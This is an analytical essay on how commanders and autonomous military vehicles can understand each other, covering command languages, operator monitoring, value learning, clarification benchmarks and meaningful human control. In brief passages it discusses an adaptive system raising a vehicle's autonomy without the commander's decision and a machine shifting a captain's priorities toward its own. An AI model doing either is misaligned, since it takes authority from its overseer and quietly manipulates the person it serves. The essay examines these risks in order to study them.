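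Each sentence corresponds to a force in the program that moves the dog. The report therefore gives only reasons that affected the movement, unlike a language model's fluent account, which can include unrelated ones. Short, simple sentences are also quick to produce. Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet point out that if a machine makes a new plan every five seconds but needs 25 seconds to compose a sentence, it must leave most of its plans unexplained.

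Even a small language leaves some ambiguity. Their English gloss of the command above requires the dog to start moving within 30 seconds, but their gloss of an almost identical command to a sheep requires the animal to arrive within 30 seconds. For a vehicle with a casualty on board, that difference could matter more than the 7 per cent detour.

JSwarm also can't express most of what the commander in the evacuation wanted to convey. It could express "go to the hospital within an hour and deliver the soldier", but its published grammar has no form for "if", so it can't express a reporting trigger. It also has no way to rank concealment above speed. An "intent" in JSwarm specifies a task but not its purpose. Hepworth and colleagues reasonably describe the language as an initial bridge between military phrasing and what a computer can process.

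The 2022 paper by Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet reports no test in which a person commands a swarm. Its evidence is a worked example in which the dog knows exactly where every sheep is. The researchers planned studies with people and intended to use a complex scenario, because participants in a simple one might see no need for explanations.

### A shared vocabulary of roles and reasons

Onto4MAT, the Ontology for Generalised Multi-Agent Teaming, is a formal vocabulary rather than a command language. Hepworth and colleagues, some of whom proposed Onto4MAT in 2022, say it represents decisions, roles, effects, constraints and justifications so that people and machines can exchange information with the same meaning. They use mission command doctrine to determine who decides what and who is accountable, and the ontology to determine how the machine represents those arrangements.

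That covers more of the commander's order than JSwarm does, since it includes reasons and who may decide. An entry for a reporting trigger could have four fields: the event, the person to tell, whether to wait for an answer, and what to do if none comes. The 5 per cent instruction would fill only the first two. The software could then prompt the commander for the others, which would reveal the ambiguity before the vehicle left.

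The commander would notice the missing information only if the software prompted for it. Because the commander spoke in English, a program has to turn the speech into entries, and a language model doing this could fill the blank fields with plausible guesses. The result would look complete and precise, so the commander would have no reason to check it.

Hepworth and colleagues suggest that Onto4MAT could encode a real mission, but they report no trial in which it did. The evacuation is not such a trial, because it is a story in which the vehicle's understanding can simply be assumed.

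### Adjusting to the person in charge

The machine may need more from the commander than her instructions. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, the 2018 survey, proposes a system that also monitors how the operator is coping and adapts in response. The system repeats four steps. Sensors collect data on the operator, the swarm and the mission. Software then converts the data into the survey's five groups of indicators, selects a change, and makes it. The system can change the swarm's freedom of action, how the operator controls it, or what the screen shows.

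Suppose a swarm patrols an area and must revisit each checkpoint within a set time, while the operator steers some of the robots herself. The software measures mission performance by counting the checkpoints visited on time, and interaction by comparing the robots she steers with those moving on their own. It judges mission complexity by how many groups the swarm has split into and how much the swarm is doing unaided. The swarm's alignment and cohesion indicate how well its automation is working, and the operator's workload describes her state. If her robots are doing worse than the others and she is overloaded, the software can take over some of them.

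To measure workload while someone is busy, the survey favours electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. One index compares the strength of three kinds of brain wave:

20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Suppose an alert operator's readings are 6 for beta, 8 for alpha and 4 for theta, which gives an index of 10. Alpha and theta tend to rise with fatigue, while beta falls. If beta falls to 5 while alpha rises to 12 and theta to 8, the index drops to 5. Prinzel and colleagues (2003), whom the survey cites, used this index to decide when participants should do a tracking task by hand and when a computer should do it. Participants whose task was assigned this way performed better and reported less workload than the control groups.

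This supports the loop's treatment of the operator in one laboratory task. The survey doesn't test the full design, and some of its rules could conflict. It proposes giving the swarm more freedom when the operator is overloaded or tired, and less when she isn't paying attention during an emergency. An exhausted officer in an emergency may well be inattentive too, so one rule would increase the swarm's freedom while the other reduced it.

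If the software gives the vehicle more freedom because the captain looks tired, a limit of 5 per cent may become 10 without her decision, though she would still be responsible for the result. Lyons more cautiously suggests that a robot that senses overload "might recommend" more autonomy for itself. A captain could also say in her order which decisions the vehicle may take over if she stops responding.

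The survey also gives a reason to instruct a swarm less often. After an instruction, its members take time to settle into a stable pattern before they are ready for another. Researchers call the benefit of leaving them alone "neglect benevolence". An operator who corrects a swarm every ten seconds may do worse than one who gives an order and waits a minute. Interruptions also slow the operator, who may need up to seven seconds to get back to what she was doing.

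### Learning what the commander values

No order can list every trade-off, but a machine might infer the commander's priorities from her responses to its proposals. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, built a system that does this in a scouting game. A person commands a group of robot scouts that have several goals, and the scouts must infer how much each goal matters to her. They propose actions and explain them, she gives feedback, and they revise their estimate. The program chooses explanations by simulating how her beliefs are changing.

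A simplified example with invented numbers shows how feedback can reveal priorities. Suppose a scout thinks its captain is equally likely to put concealment first or speed first. It proposes a fast route and explains that the route is exposed. A captain who puts concealment first would reject this 90 per cent of the time, and one who puts speed first would reject it 30 per cent of the time. When the captain rejects it, the odds that she favours concealment become 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. The scout then proposes a slow, covered route, which a captain who favours concealment would accept 80 per cent of the time and one who favours speed 20 per cent. She accepts, and the odds rise to 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent.

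The explanations make her answers informative. If she hadn't known the fast route was exposed, the scout could have learned nothing from her rejection about how she values concealment. She also learns from the exchange, because the trade-offs a scout proposes show her what it currently treats as important.

Yuan and colleagues wanted the robots' estimate of the user's values to approach her true values, and her estimate of the robots' values to approach their current ones. According to BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), an account from the researchers' own institute, the robots matched the user's values as early as a quarter of the way through the game, and users could read the robots' values accurately about halfway through.

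So the robots learned the person's priorities before the person understood the robots. In command, the vehicle would have the right priorities for a time before the captain could tell. During that time she would probably keep checking and overruling it, which would be justified given what she knew.

The result is the most direct evidence here that people and machines can learn about each other while they work, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that they can reach this mutual understanding in real time. But the scouts already had a list of goals and only had to find the weights. In the evacuation, the vehicle's list might not have included protecting the rest of the unit, which was another reason to stay hidden, and adjusting the weights would not have revealed that missing goal.

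The captain's priorities may also change. Suppose that, after those two answers, the casualty's condition worsens and the captain accepts a fast, exposed route. Under the same assumptions, a captain who puts concealment first would do this one time in ten, and one who puts speed first would do it seven times in ten. The scout's odds in favor of concealment fall from 12:1 to 12:7, so it still estimates that she probably puts concealment first, whereas a human subordinate would have seen the casualty and understood at once that her priorities had changed.

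Feedback can also mislead the scout. If she rejected the fast route because she had heard it was mined, the scout would wrongly infer that she cares a great deal about concealment. It would keep choosing slow routes, and she might never connect this with an answer she gave an hour earlier. Tellability would help here by letting her add a reason to her rejection.

In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues write that systems that learn by reward usually depend on reward functions that designers fix in advance, and that researchers often model alignment with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game between a person and a robot. Both players want the same outcome, but only the person knows at the start what it is. This assumption does not always hold for commanders, who sometimes discover what they want when they see the options.

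### How people talk to machine teammates

The scouts in the game offered proposals for the person to judge, but when people write their own messages, they may not give a machine what it needs. *Understanding human-machine team communication from an explainable-AI perspective* (Roig Vilamala, Furby and colleagues, 2025) compared how people communicated with human and AI-controlled robot teammates in scenarios such as disaster relief. People's messages varied with their strategy, but they consistently treated the two kinds of teammate differently. They tended to give the AI explicit orders and to send the humans vaguer messages that relied on implicit understanding.

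If officers do the same, they will tend to leave out the purpose when they address a machine. A captain might tell a lieutenant, "The clinic's nearly out of water," and trust him to work out what to do, but tell a vehicle to take 400 litres to the clinic by the main road. The second message is clearer, but if the clinic has moved, only the first gives the subordinate a reason to look for it.

Roig Vilamala and colleagues also found that modern language models could identify the explanatory intent of messages as well as people could. They suggest that people may not need to address AI teammates differently from human ones if developers fully integrate such models. Full integration matters because a language model might recognize the remark about the clinic as a request, while the route planner it is connected to accepts only a destination and a time.

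Other recent trials tested different parts of the exchange. Besch and colleagues' robot arm used a language model to explain itself and let the user correct its information about the kitchen, and Tang and colleagues' program tracked what people believed during an argument. Both trials dealt with facts or opinions about a fairly simple situation, and neither tested whether a machine can follow the purpose of an order when its wording no longer fits, an ability assumed in the evacuation story.

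### What the exchange costs

To detect when the captain is overloaded, the vehicle has to monitor her. A headset that records brain activity would be awkward in the field, and heart monitor readings can reflect other kinds of strain as well as mental strain. If she has just run for cover, her pulse will be high even if her mind is clear. Officers may also object to a permanent record of their fatigue and stress, particularly if superiors could use it in promotion decisions. A "busy" button would give the vehicle less information, but the captain would control it and know what it meant.

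A machine that can predict how the captain will respond may also influence her. Preece and Cerutti mention that a system could learn enough about people to nudge their behaviour in particular directions. In Yuan and colleagues' scheme, the person's true values stay fixed and the robots adjust to them. But a vehicle that keeps stressing concealment in its explanations might instead shift the captain's priorities towards its own. Their values would agree in either case, so agreement alone wouldn't show whose values had changed.

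The exchange also depends on the communication link. The 2018 survey reports that higher bandwidth lets an interface collect the states of more robots at a time, and that delays make the interaction worse. It suggests a display that predicts what the swarm is doing while the operator waits for fresh data. Text needs far less bandwidth than pictures. A message of 150 characters takes about 1,200 bits, which a link carrying 1,200 bits a second can send in one second. A one-megabyte photograph of the fallen tree would take nearly two hours over the same link, so a commander who needs to see the tree may have to rely on a written description.

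Every transmission can also help an enemy. One of Hepworth and colleagues' main arguments for delegating is that constant supervision gives an opponent more openings for electronic warfare. But their own order requires the vehicle to report immediately when its exposure rises, which is when a radio signal may be most likely to give it away. The commander might have done better to let the vehicle hide first and report later, or to say that silence would mean it was following the plan.

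An intercepted statement of purpose may show an enemy what the whole unit is trying to do, whereas an intercepted route shows only where one vehicle is going. A captured vehicle that has learned the captain's priorities could also reveal what she is willing to sacrifice. If a vehicle accepts new knowledge from anyone with the right radio, an enemy can falsely tell it that the bridge is open. Preece and Cerutti warn that mixed teams of people and machines are especially open to exploitation in such conditions, and they want the machines to keep track of uncertainty.

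Most of these drawbacks are smaller before the vehicle leaves. The commander and the vehicle are in the same place, they can communicate without a long-range radio, and a misunderstanding takes a minute to correct. An army with limited money for two-way communication might therefore gain more from a back brief that covers the blocked track and the lost signal than from a better link for discussing them on the way.

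## How mutual understanding can be measured

A back brief is worth the minute it takes only if the commander and the vehicle understand each other better afterwards, so an army needs a way to check whether they do. Hepworth and colleagues criticised studies that measured only the person's understanding, mostly with questionnaires and scales. They add that a fixed questionnaire is poorly suited to the subject because the information people see and the questions worth asking about it change during a mission. In their view, most of the literature on "machine understanding" doesn't provide a suitable measure either, because it is philosophy, judges a language model by conversation, or confuses understanding with explainability.

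### Measuring the person's side

The simplest method is to ask people how well they understand. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) had 20 students and staff at the University of Birmingham take a simulated robot through a disaster site to a victim and back. Operators could steer with a joypad or click on a destination and let the robot drive there. Only the operator could switch between these modes for ten of the participants, while the robot's software could also switch for the other ten. Each run included 30 seconds in which the operator had to solve puzzles about rotated shapes and 30 seconds in which the researchers added noise to the robot's laser scanner.

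In a study by Chiou and colleagues, each participant did five identical runs and rated six statements from 1 to 5 after each run. Two of the statements measured shared understanding: "I accurately perceived the robot's intentions" and "The robot accurately perceived my intentions". The researchers report that operators came to understand the system, and that this understanding grew over time when the robot could also switch modes.

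The operator rated both statements but could not see what the software had registered about her. The software decided when to switch by comparing the robot's speed with the speed a navigation planner would expect on the way to the destination. She could therefore strongly agree that the robot had perceived her intentions even if the software had little information about them beyond a point on a map. Five runs over the same course may also have made the robot seem easier to understand than it would be elsewhere.

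A machine's outward behavior can also affect ratings. *Understanding Is a Process* (Blaha, Abrams and colleagues, 2022) describes research in which interaction seemed more natural when robots looked at the speaker or nodded at suitable moments. A vehicle with a nodding camera might score higher on the second statement even if its planner were unchanged.

To test an operator's understanding rather than rely on impressions, a researcher can use Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The researcher freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions such as where the vehicle is, why it slowed down and where it will be in five minutes, then checks the answers against the simulator's records. But the method tests what the operator can remember, and an operator who knows where to look on the screen may not need to remember much. It also requires a simulation,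 because a real operation cannot be frozen.

Testers can also ask the operator what the machine will do next, then compare her answer with what it does. The lending and flat-pricing experiments used versions of this method. A high score can mean little if the machine's behaviour rarely varies. If a vehicle takes the main road on nine trips out of ten, an operator who always answers "main road" will be right 90 per cent of the time. Testers should therefore include many cases in which the vehicle does something unusual. Even then, a correct prediction doesn't show that the operator knows the reason for the vehicle's choice, which she may need to know when it goes somewhere new.

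Researchers can also try to draw out a person's mental model and compare it with a teammate's. They can ask people to sort cards into groups, rate how closely ideas are related, draw diagrams or think aloud while they work. These methods can locate a gap in understanding. In an example from Blaha and colleagues, a novice mechanic draws an engine and talks through a repair, and an expert can then tell whether the novice is unsure of the engine's layout or the repair procedure.

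However, two people's mental models can match even when both are wrong, and the models change as teammates get to know each other. The comparison is also hard to extend to a machine. An engineer could have a vehicle's language model rate the same pairs of ideas that the captain rated, but the ratings might have nothing to do with how the vehicle's planner chooses a route. Tests of whether someone can work out what others believe don't measure how often they do it, and Blaha and colleagues cite studies in which adults who had this ability rarely used it in real interactions.

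### Probing for breakdowns

Blaha and colleagues, most of whom worked for US Air Force, Army and Navy laboratories, object to any single test of understanding. A pass-or-fail test treats understanding as a state, and an agent can pass without the knowledge the test was meant to detect. They describe understanding as a process of acquiring, integrating and expressing knowledge as the task requires. Failures are useful because they show where this process broke down.

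One example is ALVINN, an early autonomous vehicle. It had learned to use the amount of grass beside the road as a substitute for the road's curvature, and it behaved unexpectedly where there was no grass. A test on grassy roads would not have exposed this reliance on grass.

They propose a series of questions, or probes, each based on one kind of information that a good explanation contains. The questions in the table are invented examples that a tester could ask the vehicle or its operator.

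| Kind of probe | Example question |
|---|---|
| Relevant information | Does the grass beside the road affect the steering? |
| Relevant distinctions | How deep must a ford be before the vehicle turns back? |
| Relevant relationships | Must the vehicle have a radio signal before it leaves its route? |
| Counterfactuals | If the enemy drone left, which route would the vehicle take? |
| Generalisations | What do the places where the vehicle stops have in common? |
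| Analogies | Which earlier obstacle is this locked gate most like? |

Suppose a captain tells a vehicle to put concealment before speed because a drone is watching the valley, and a tester asks the vehicle which route it would take if the drone were gone. If it answers "the fast road" and takes that road in a simulation without the drone, it has probably connected the restriction to its reason. If it answers "the covered track", it may be treating concealment as a goal in itself. If it answers "the fast road" but takes the covered track in the simulation, the breakdown lies between the software that answers questions and the software that drives. None of these results settles whether the vehicle "understands the order", but each helps an engineer decide what to check next.

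Blaha and colleagues also distinguish non-understanding, where the receiver knows that something has gone wrong, from misunderstanding, where the receiver hasn't noticed yet. Someone who knows she hasn't understood usually asks a question. Counting the questions in a radio log would therefore find non-understandings but miss misunderstandings, such as the one that sent a doctor to the wrong gate.

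Blaha and colleagues' most disputable claim is that natural language is the best method for probing understanding, and perhaps the only one. They argue that a robot that plays tennis well does not understand the game unless it can communicate in symbols, for example to say why it would lob the ball over a player at the net. This standard is too strict for a driver who gets a vehicle across every stream but can't explain how. It is also too lenient on current language models, which can explain a lob fluently without being able to play one. Language is convenient for asking the question, but the tester should check the answer against behaviour where possible. Blaha and colleagues left the design of experiments to future work.

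### Testing the machine's side

Commanders judge a lieutenant by whether he repeats an order accurately, acts well when the order doesn't cover the situation, and asks questions at the right moments. A tester could judge a machine in the same ways.

For the back brief, the tester could borrow a score from language processing. Suppose an order contains ten requirements, and the vehicle's back brief lists eight, of which six are correct. Its precision is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.60. The usual combined score, called F1, is

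2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

A vehicle that played back a recording of the order would score a perfect 1. The list of requirements should therefore include some that the order implies but doesn't state, such as what to do if the radio fails.

Officers could write test cases for situations the order doesn't cover and keep them from the developer. Pairs of cases that differ only in the purpose of the order would be especially informative. For example, a captain orders a vehicle to take water to a clinic whose patients have moved to a school. In one case she has explained that the patients need the water, and in the other that engineers need it to flush the clinic's pipes. A vehicle that goes to the same building both times is not using the purpose she gave.

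Some test cases should concern limits so obvious that nobody states them. In *Machine Understanding of Harms*, Jebari and Greenberg (2026) propose analysing verbs such as "crush", "puncture" and "poison" to find what an autonomous system must track to avoid harm. To recognise that it might crush something, a vehicle would need information about weight, contact and how much the thing underneath can bear. A tester could vary each of these in turn.

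Recent benchmarks have concentrated on how AI systems ask questions, and most test language-model agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes two of them. LHAW, by Pu and colleagues, has 285 task versions with missing information, and models differ widely in how they seek clarification. HiL-Bench, by Elfeki and colleagues, penalises an agent both for asking too much and for failing to refer a problem to a person.

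Penalising both unnecessary questions and failures to ask matters because an agent can avoid one error by making the other. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask, reports that its agent asked before answering 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. It made the right decision about whether to ask for 83.95 per cent of all instructions, vague and clear. An agent that always asked would score 100 per cent on the first measure, but only 50 per cent on the second if half the instructions were clear.

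The question also has to be useful. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Its training method rewards a question by how much the reply raises the log-probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer. Suppose that probability is 0.2 before the reply. If the reply to "Is the water for the patients or the pipes?" raises it to 0.8, the gain is log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 2 bits. The gain is zero if the question is "Can you tell me more?" and the reply leaves the probability at 0.2.

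*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise agents' success rate by 15.3 percentage points on tasks with unclear goals. Without clarification, agents did 12.5 points worse when information about the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous, but with clarification they would do an estimated 5 points better. Perhaps a missing detail is easier to notice than a second meaning. If so, an ambiguous order such as the commander's "notify me with a recommendation" is more dangerous than one that omits a detail, because a vehicle can adopt one reading without detecting another.

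Clarification did much less to stop agents breaking constraints, which is a problem for a commander who relies on constraints to restrain a machine's initiative. How often agents asked for clarification also varied substantially with the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. An army should therefore test the complete vehicle rather than rely on a score for the language model inside it.

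### Whether passing the tests is understanding

Even if a machine passed all these tests, researchers would still disagree about whether it understood its orders. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this disagreement to the question of whether good performance constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it.

Two hypothetical programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of past observations and gets 83 per cent of a test right. EQUATION calculates the distance as d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It ignores air friction and gets 76 per cent right. Someone who equates understanding with the test score will prefer LOOK-UP. On a model-based account, which judges understanding by what a system represents internally, EQUATION understands falling better because it represents how distance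 depends on time.

An ability-based account, which is based only on performance, can also favour EQUATION if performance on new cases is included, because LOOK-UP has no answer for a time missing from its table. Both accounts therefore give a tester reason to use situations that the order and the training didn't cover.

A human and a machine that agree on tested cases can still disagree on untested ones. Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe a system trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. An army would want to know this before using such a system in a damaged city, because detours might depend on streets that don't exist. But methods for examining a system's internal model work only under limited conditions, and an accurate map doesn't help if the planner doesn't use it.

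*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) combines the two approaches. In his account, a system understands a property of a target if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding, partly because what they learn is only weakly unified.

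Others argue that understanding takes more than a model and good predictions. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the philosophy lecturer Cheryl Chen says that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world" in a way that ChatGPT is not. People who say it is raining, for example, have usually felt rain. A vehicle with wheels and cameras on a wet track partly meets this objection, but if understanding requires felt experience, scores for back briefs or detours cannot show that a machine understands.

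The dispute affects what testers can honestly claim in a report. The claim that "the vehicle understands commander's intent" depends on a contested definition and doesn't specify the vehicle or the orders. Whichever of these accounts is correct, a commander could use a more specific finding, such as "This vehicle, with this software, acted as the order's purpose required in 46 of 50 unseen supply missions."

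### Ten cases, two sets of predictions

To test whether the captain and the vehicle understand each other, we need each to predict the other's choices in the same cases, because separate scores don't show this. All the entries in the table below are invented. The captain writes down what she would want done, and the vehicle's choice comes from a simulation. Each predicts the other's choice without seeing it.

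| Case | Captain's choice | Vehicle's choice | Captain's prediction of vehicle | Vehicle's prediction of captain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tree across track | Go on | Go on | Go on | Go on |
| 2. Flooded ford | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 3. People on road | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 4. Radio signal lost | Go on | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 5. Drone overhead | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 6. Casualty's pulse weakens | Go on | Wait | Wait | Wait |
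| 7. Unknown car behind | Go on | Go on | Wait | Go on |
| 8. Closed gate | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 9. Old report on bridge | Wait | Go on | Wait | Go on |
| 10. Nightfall | Go on | Go on | Go on | Go on |

The captain and the vehicle make the same choice in seven cases. The captain correctly predicts the vehicle's choice in eight, and the vehicle correctly predicts hers in seven. Both predictions are correct in six.

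The vehicle's seven correct predictions are weak evidence that it understands the captain, because its software always predicted that she would choose what the vehicle had chosen. This method requires no information about her. Its score equals the rate at which she and the vehicle agree, and its prediction is wrong whenever they differ.

In cases 4 and 6, the captain knows that the vehicle will wait when she would want it to go on, so she can add an instruction before it leaves. Case 9 is worse because nothing prompts either to contact the other. She expects the vehicle to wait at the bridge, while its software predicts that she would approve of crossing.

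Compare this vehicle, A, with an invented vehicle B that agrees with the captain less often.

| Measure | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Captain predicts vehicle correctly | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Vehicle predicts captain correctly | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Both predictions correct | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Both correct when choices differ | 0 of 3 | 5 of 6 |

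Left alone, vehicle A would do what the captain wants more often than vehicle B would. But the captain and vehicle B can both predict nearly all their disagreements, so she can change the order or it can ask her. A tester who measured only agreement would miss this advantage, and so would one who measured only how well the captain predicts each vehicle, because she predicts A almost as well as B.

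A real test would need many more than ten cases, especially ones where the captain and the vehicle choose differently. With ten cases and two options in each, someone tossing a coin would get at least eight right about one time in 18. The tester would also have to repeat some cases after every software update.

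## Whether command needs mutual understanding or only predictable behaviour

An army could skip half of these tests if it cared only whether the captain can predict what the vehicle will do. She can plan around a machine whose behaviour she knows, even if its software has no record of what she wants or why. Soldiers already rely on rifles, which understand nothing, and on dogs, which can't explain their actions.

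### The handler and the dog

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations mainly serve the engineers who design and repair a system. Soldiers need to be able to predict what it will do, which they learn by training with it. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so explainability is barely an issue for them. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the signals of a radar station, and a soldier who knows when it works and when it fails can use it responsibly without an explanation of its "reasons".

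With more complex systems, the usefulness of an explanation depends largely on who would read it and when. If a weapon operates with nobody watching, nobody can use its explanations during the mission. Reading them beforehand helps little, because the weapon's choices will depend on details such as the light and the angle of approach, and a list of everything that might matter would be too long to use. Someone who is watching may have only seconds, so a full explanation may take too long to read, and a short one may omit the factor that is about to cause a mistake.

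An explanation can also look useful when it is worthless. Wood borrows an example from Cynthia Rudin in which a program marks the parts of a photograph that support the label "Siberian husky". The program marks almost the same parts of the photograph as support for the label "flute".

Wood worries more that an army will treat explainability as a "check box" and let anyone operate the system. He wants each machine, or small group of linked machines, to have its own handler, who ideally trains alongside it. He compares this to handling a combat dog, and gives the example of his own pet, Buddy, whose sniffs he can sort into six kinds. One kind means Buddy has found food and needs to go on the lead before he eats something poisonous. Wood could describe that sniff to a stranger as faster and more frantic, but the stranger wouldn't know what to compare it with. An animal psychologist might know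 more about why dogs sniff and still be worse than Wood at predicting what Buddy will do.

Wood's military example is the American cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. He blames poor teamwork between people and machines, and poor communication between units, rather than a lack of explanation. But the account he quotes also lists "a poor human–machine interface" among the causes, so a better display might have helped the crew as much as better training.

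Wood argues against relying on explanations but leaves room for understanding. He writes that familiarity "breeds a sort of understanding that mere explanations cannot capture". Abbass and colleagues could accept that, since their 2024 editorial also counts demonstrations and data as evidence. The disagreement is over whether the machine must understand the human. A dog, for example, can search a building without knowing why its handler wants it searched.

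The comparison with dogs fails for mission command because a handler gives the dog a task and usually stays close, while a captain gives her lieutenant a purpose and may not hear from him for hours. When something happens that the order doesn't cover, she can still guess what he will do, because she can work out what the purpose requires and expect him to do the same. With a vehicle that has no representation of the purpose, she has to learn how it responds to each kind of event, and a campaign will produce more kinds than she can learn. A machine that could work from her purpose would therefore be easier to predict.

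Familiarity can also mislead. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its software gives extra weight to familiar data when it chooses which beacon to follow. The soldiers come to think it has bonded with him. They would predict its behaviour correctly until the sergeant lent his beacon to somebody else. An engineer's explanation would have helped them.

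### Control or command

A stricter tradition holds that predicting a machine is not enough and that a person must be able to stop it. Its usual name is meaningful human control. Hepworth and colleagues define this as a supervisory relationship in which a human operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. Drawing on work by Ekelhof and Eklund, they list four common requirements:

- Operators have the training and information to make informed decisions about the system.
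- They have a way to intervene, and enough time to use it.
- Designers have tested the system thoroughly, and it behaves predictably and reliably.
- Someone is accountable at every stage, from design to disposal.

The first two requirements depend on human understanding, because an operator who can't tell when to press the stop button has only nominal control.

Hepworth and colleagues think this standard suits machines with little autonomy and becomes self-defeating as autonomy grows. An army wastes its money if it buys a vehicle because it can decide quickly and then makes it wait for a person. An enemy can also jam the radio link that supervision depends on. Hepworth and colleagues therefore propose meaningful human command, in which the commander sets the purpose and limits, and the machine decides how to act within them.

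The term comes from Devitt (2023), who modelled her version on the advance care directive, a document in which patients record what treatment they would accept if they could not speak for themselves. Devitt's directives list actions a machine may take in various scenarios. Hepworth and colleagues rely instead on the commander's intent and the unit's existing rules, training and chain of responsibility.

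Wood's handler predicts what the machine will do. Hepworth and colleagues say this may not always be possible, and aim instead to shape the machine's choices with constraints and preferences like those that guide the commander. Suppose the captain tells a vehicle to stay west of the river and avoid villages. She may not know which track it will take, but she knows where it shouldn't go. For a supply run, that may be all she needs, provided she has set the right limits and the vehicle keeps to them.

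Control and command differ less than their names suggest. Both require tested machines, trained people and someone to answer for the result. Hepworth and colleagues also want the commander to understand what the machine can do before she gives her intent, but they give up the ability to intervene at any moment. That loss matters little when a supply vehicle takes a wrong turn, because it can drive back, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building. They claim that their framework covers all military AI, including weapons, yet their worked example is an unarmed vehicle carrying a casualty. Even if such a vehicle succeeded in practice, it would provide little evidence about whether to give up the power to call off an attack.

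Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* reports that soldiers in experiments by DARPA and the US Army tried to micromanage their drones and ground robots, which slowed their reactions and restricted their tactics. Hepworth and colleagues could cite this as some evidence for their view. But it is also reasonable to micromanage a robot whose next move you can't guess, and ordering soldiers to stop wouldn't make the robot any easier to predict.

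### From "yes and no" to "yes"

Delegation within limits is enough only if the machine can work from an order's purpose, which is why the ratings of mission command's principles matter. Viher (2020), reviewing Bunker's *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, summarises the reasons behind the original ratings. The table shows them beside the 2026 revision.

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Bunker's reason | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
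|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | Trust is emotional and grows out of shared experience | No |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Machines can share the logic of a situation but not its morality | Yes (functional confidence) |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Machines cope only with mathematically well-defined problems | Yes |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | The same | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | The same | Yes (functionally bounded) |
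| Risk acceptance | Yes | Machines can calculate possible outcomes | Yes |

Bunker also rated competence, with a "yes", but the revision leaves it out.

Part of the change reflects real progress. In 2020 Bunker could point out that computers had beaten people only in well-defined settings such as chess, Go and poker. Current language models can turn a loosely worded request into a plan, so a higher rating for orders is easy to defend.

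The new rating for shared understanding is different, because Bunker's objection was about morality. AUSA, which published his paper, quotes him as writing that machines have no morals or emotions, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". Hepworth and colleagues don't claim that machines now have any of these. The rating went up partly because they required less than he did, only a functional model of the mission.

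Their label, "functional confidence", is also a problem because it describes confidence that runs only one way, from the commander to the machine. They rate mutual trust "no" for that reason, yet they give the same confidence as their reason for rating shared understanding "yes". If one-way confidence isn't enough for mutual trust, it is hard to see why it should be enough for shared understanding.

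They could reply that the ratings concern "applicability", so "yes" means only that an army can sensibly ask a machine for shared understanding, not that any machine has it. This would fit their admission, later in the same chapter, that nobody has yet defined a machine's understanding. But then the rating gives a commander no reason to delegate anything. If "yes" means that the machine does share her understanding, they need to define that understanding, because otherwise no test could show the rating to be wrong.

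The 2024 editorial, which Abbass also co-wrote, sets a stricter standard that includes self-assessment and continual checks on whether the receiver has understood. When a captain gives an order, the receiver is the machine, so it would have to assess its own understanding of the order and report any doubt. The vehicle in the 2026 evacuation story repeats its mission and constraints but never checks whether it has misread them. Its closest equivalent to self-assessment is a review after it delivers the casualty, which is too late to prevent the harm a misreading would cause.

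A narrower rating could reconcile the chapter and the editorial, such as "yes, for the kinds of order this machine has passed tests on, if it can also flag the orders it is unsure about". A captain could act on that rating, though it is less striking than a plain "yes".

### How much prediction testing can buy

Wood's alternative also relies on testing. Suppose a vehicle completes 300 trial missions without a serious mistake. If its true rate of serious mistakes were 1 per cent, it would do this only about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Its handler can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, as long as the real missions resemble the trials. If the trials took place in dry weather and the war starts in the snow, the 300 successful trials are much weaker evidence of how the vehicle will perform.

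Hepworth and colleagues suggest giving robots the equivalent of a rank, partly to indicate which missions they suit. A rank earned in trials would save the captain from reading test reports. But when an army promotes a lieutenant, it assumes that his judgement will carry over to situations he hasn't met before, and the robot's trials don't show whether its judgement will.

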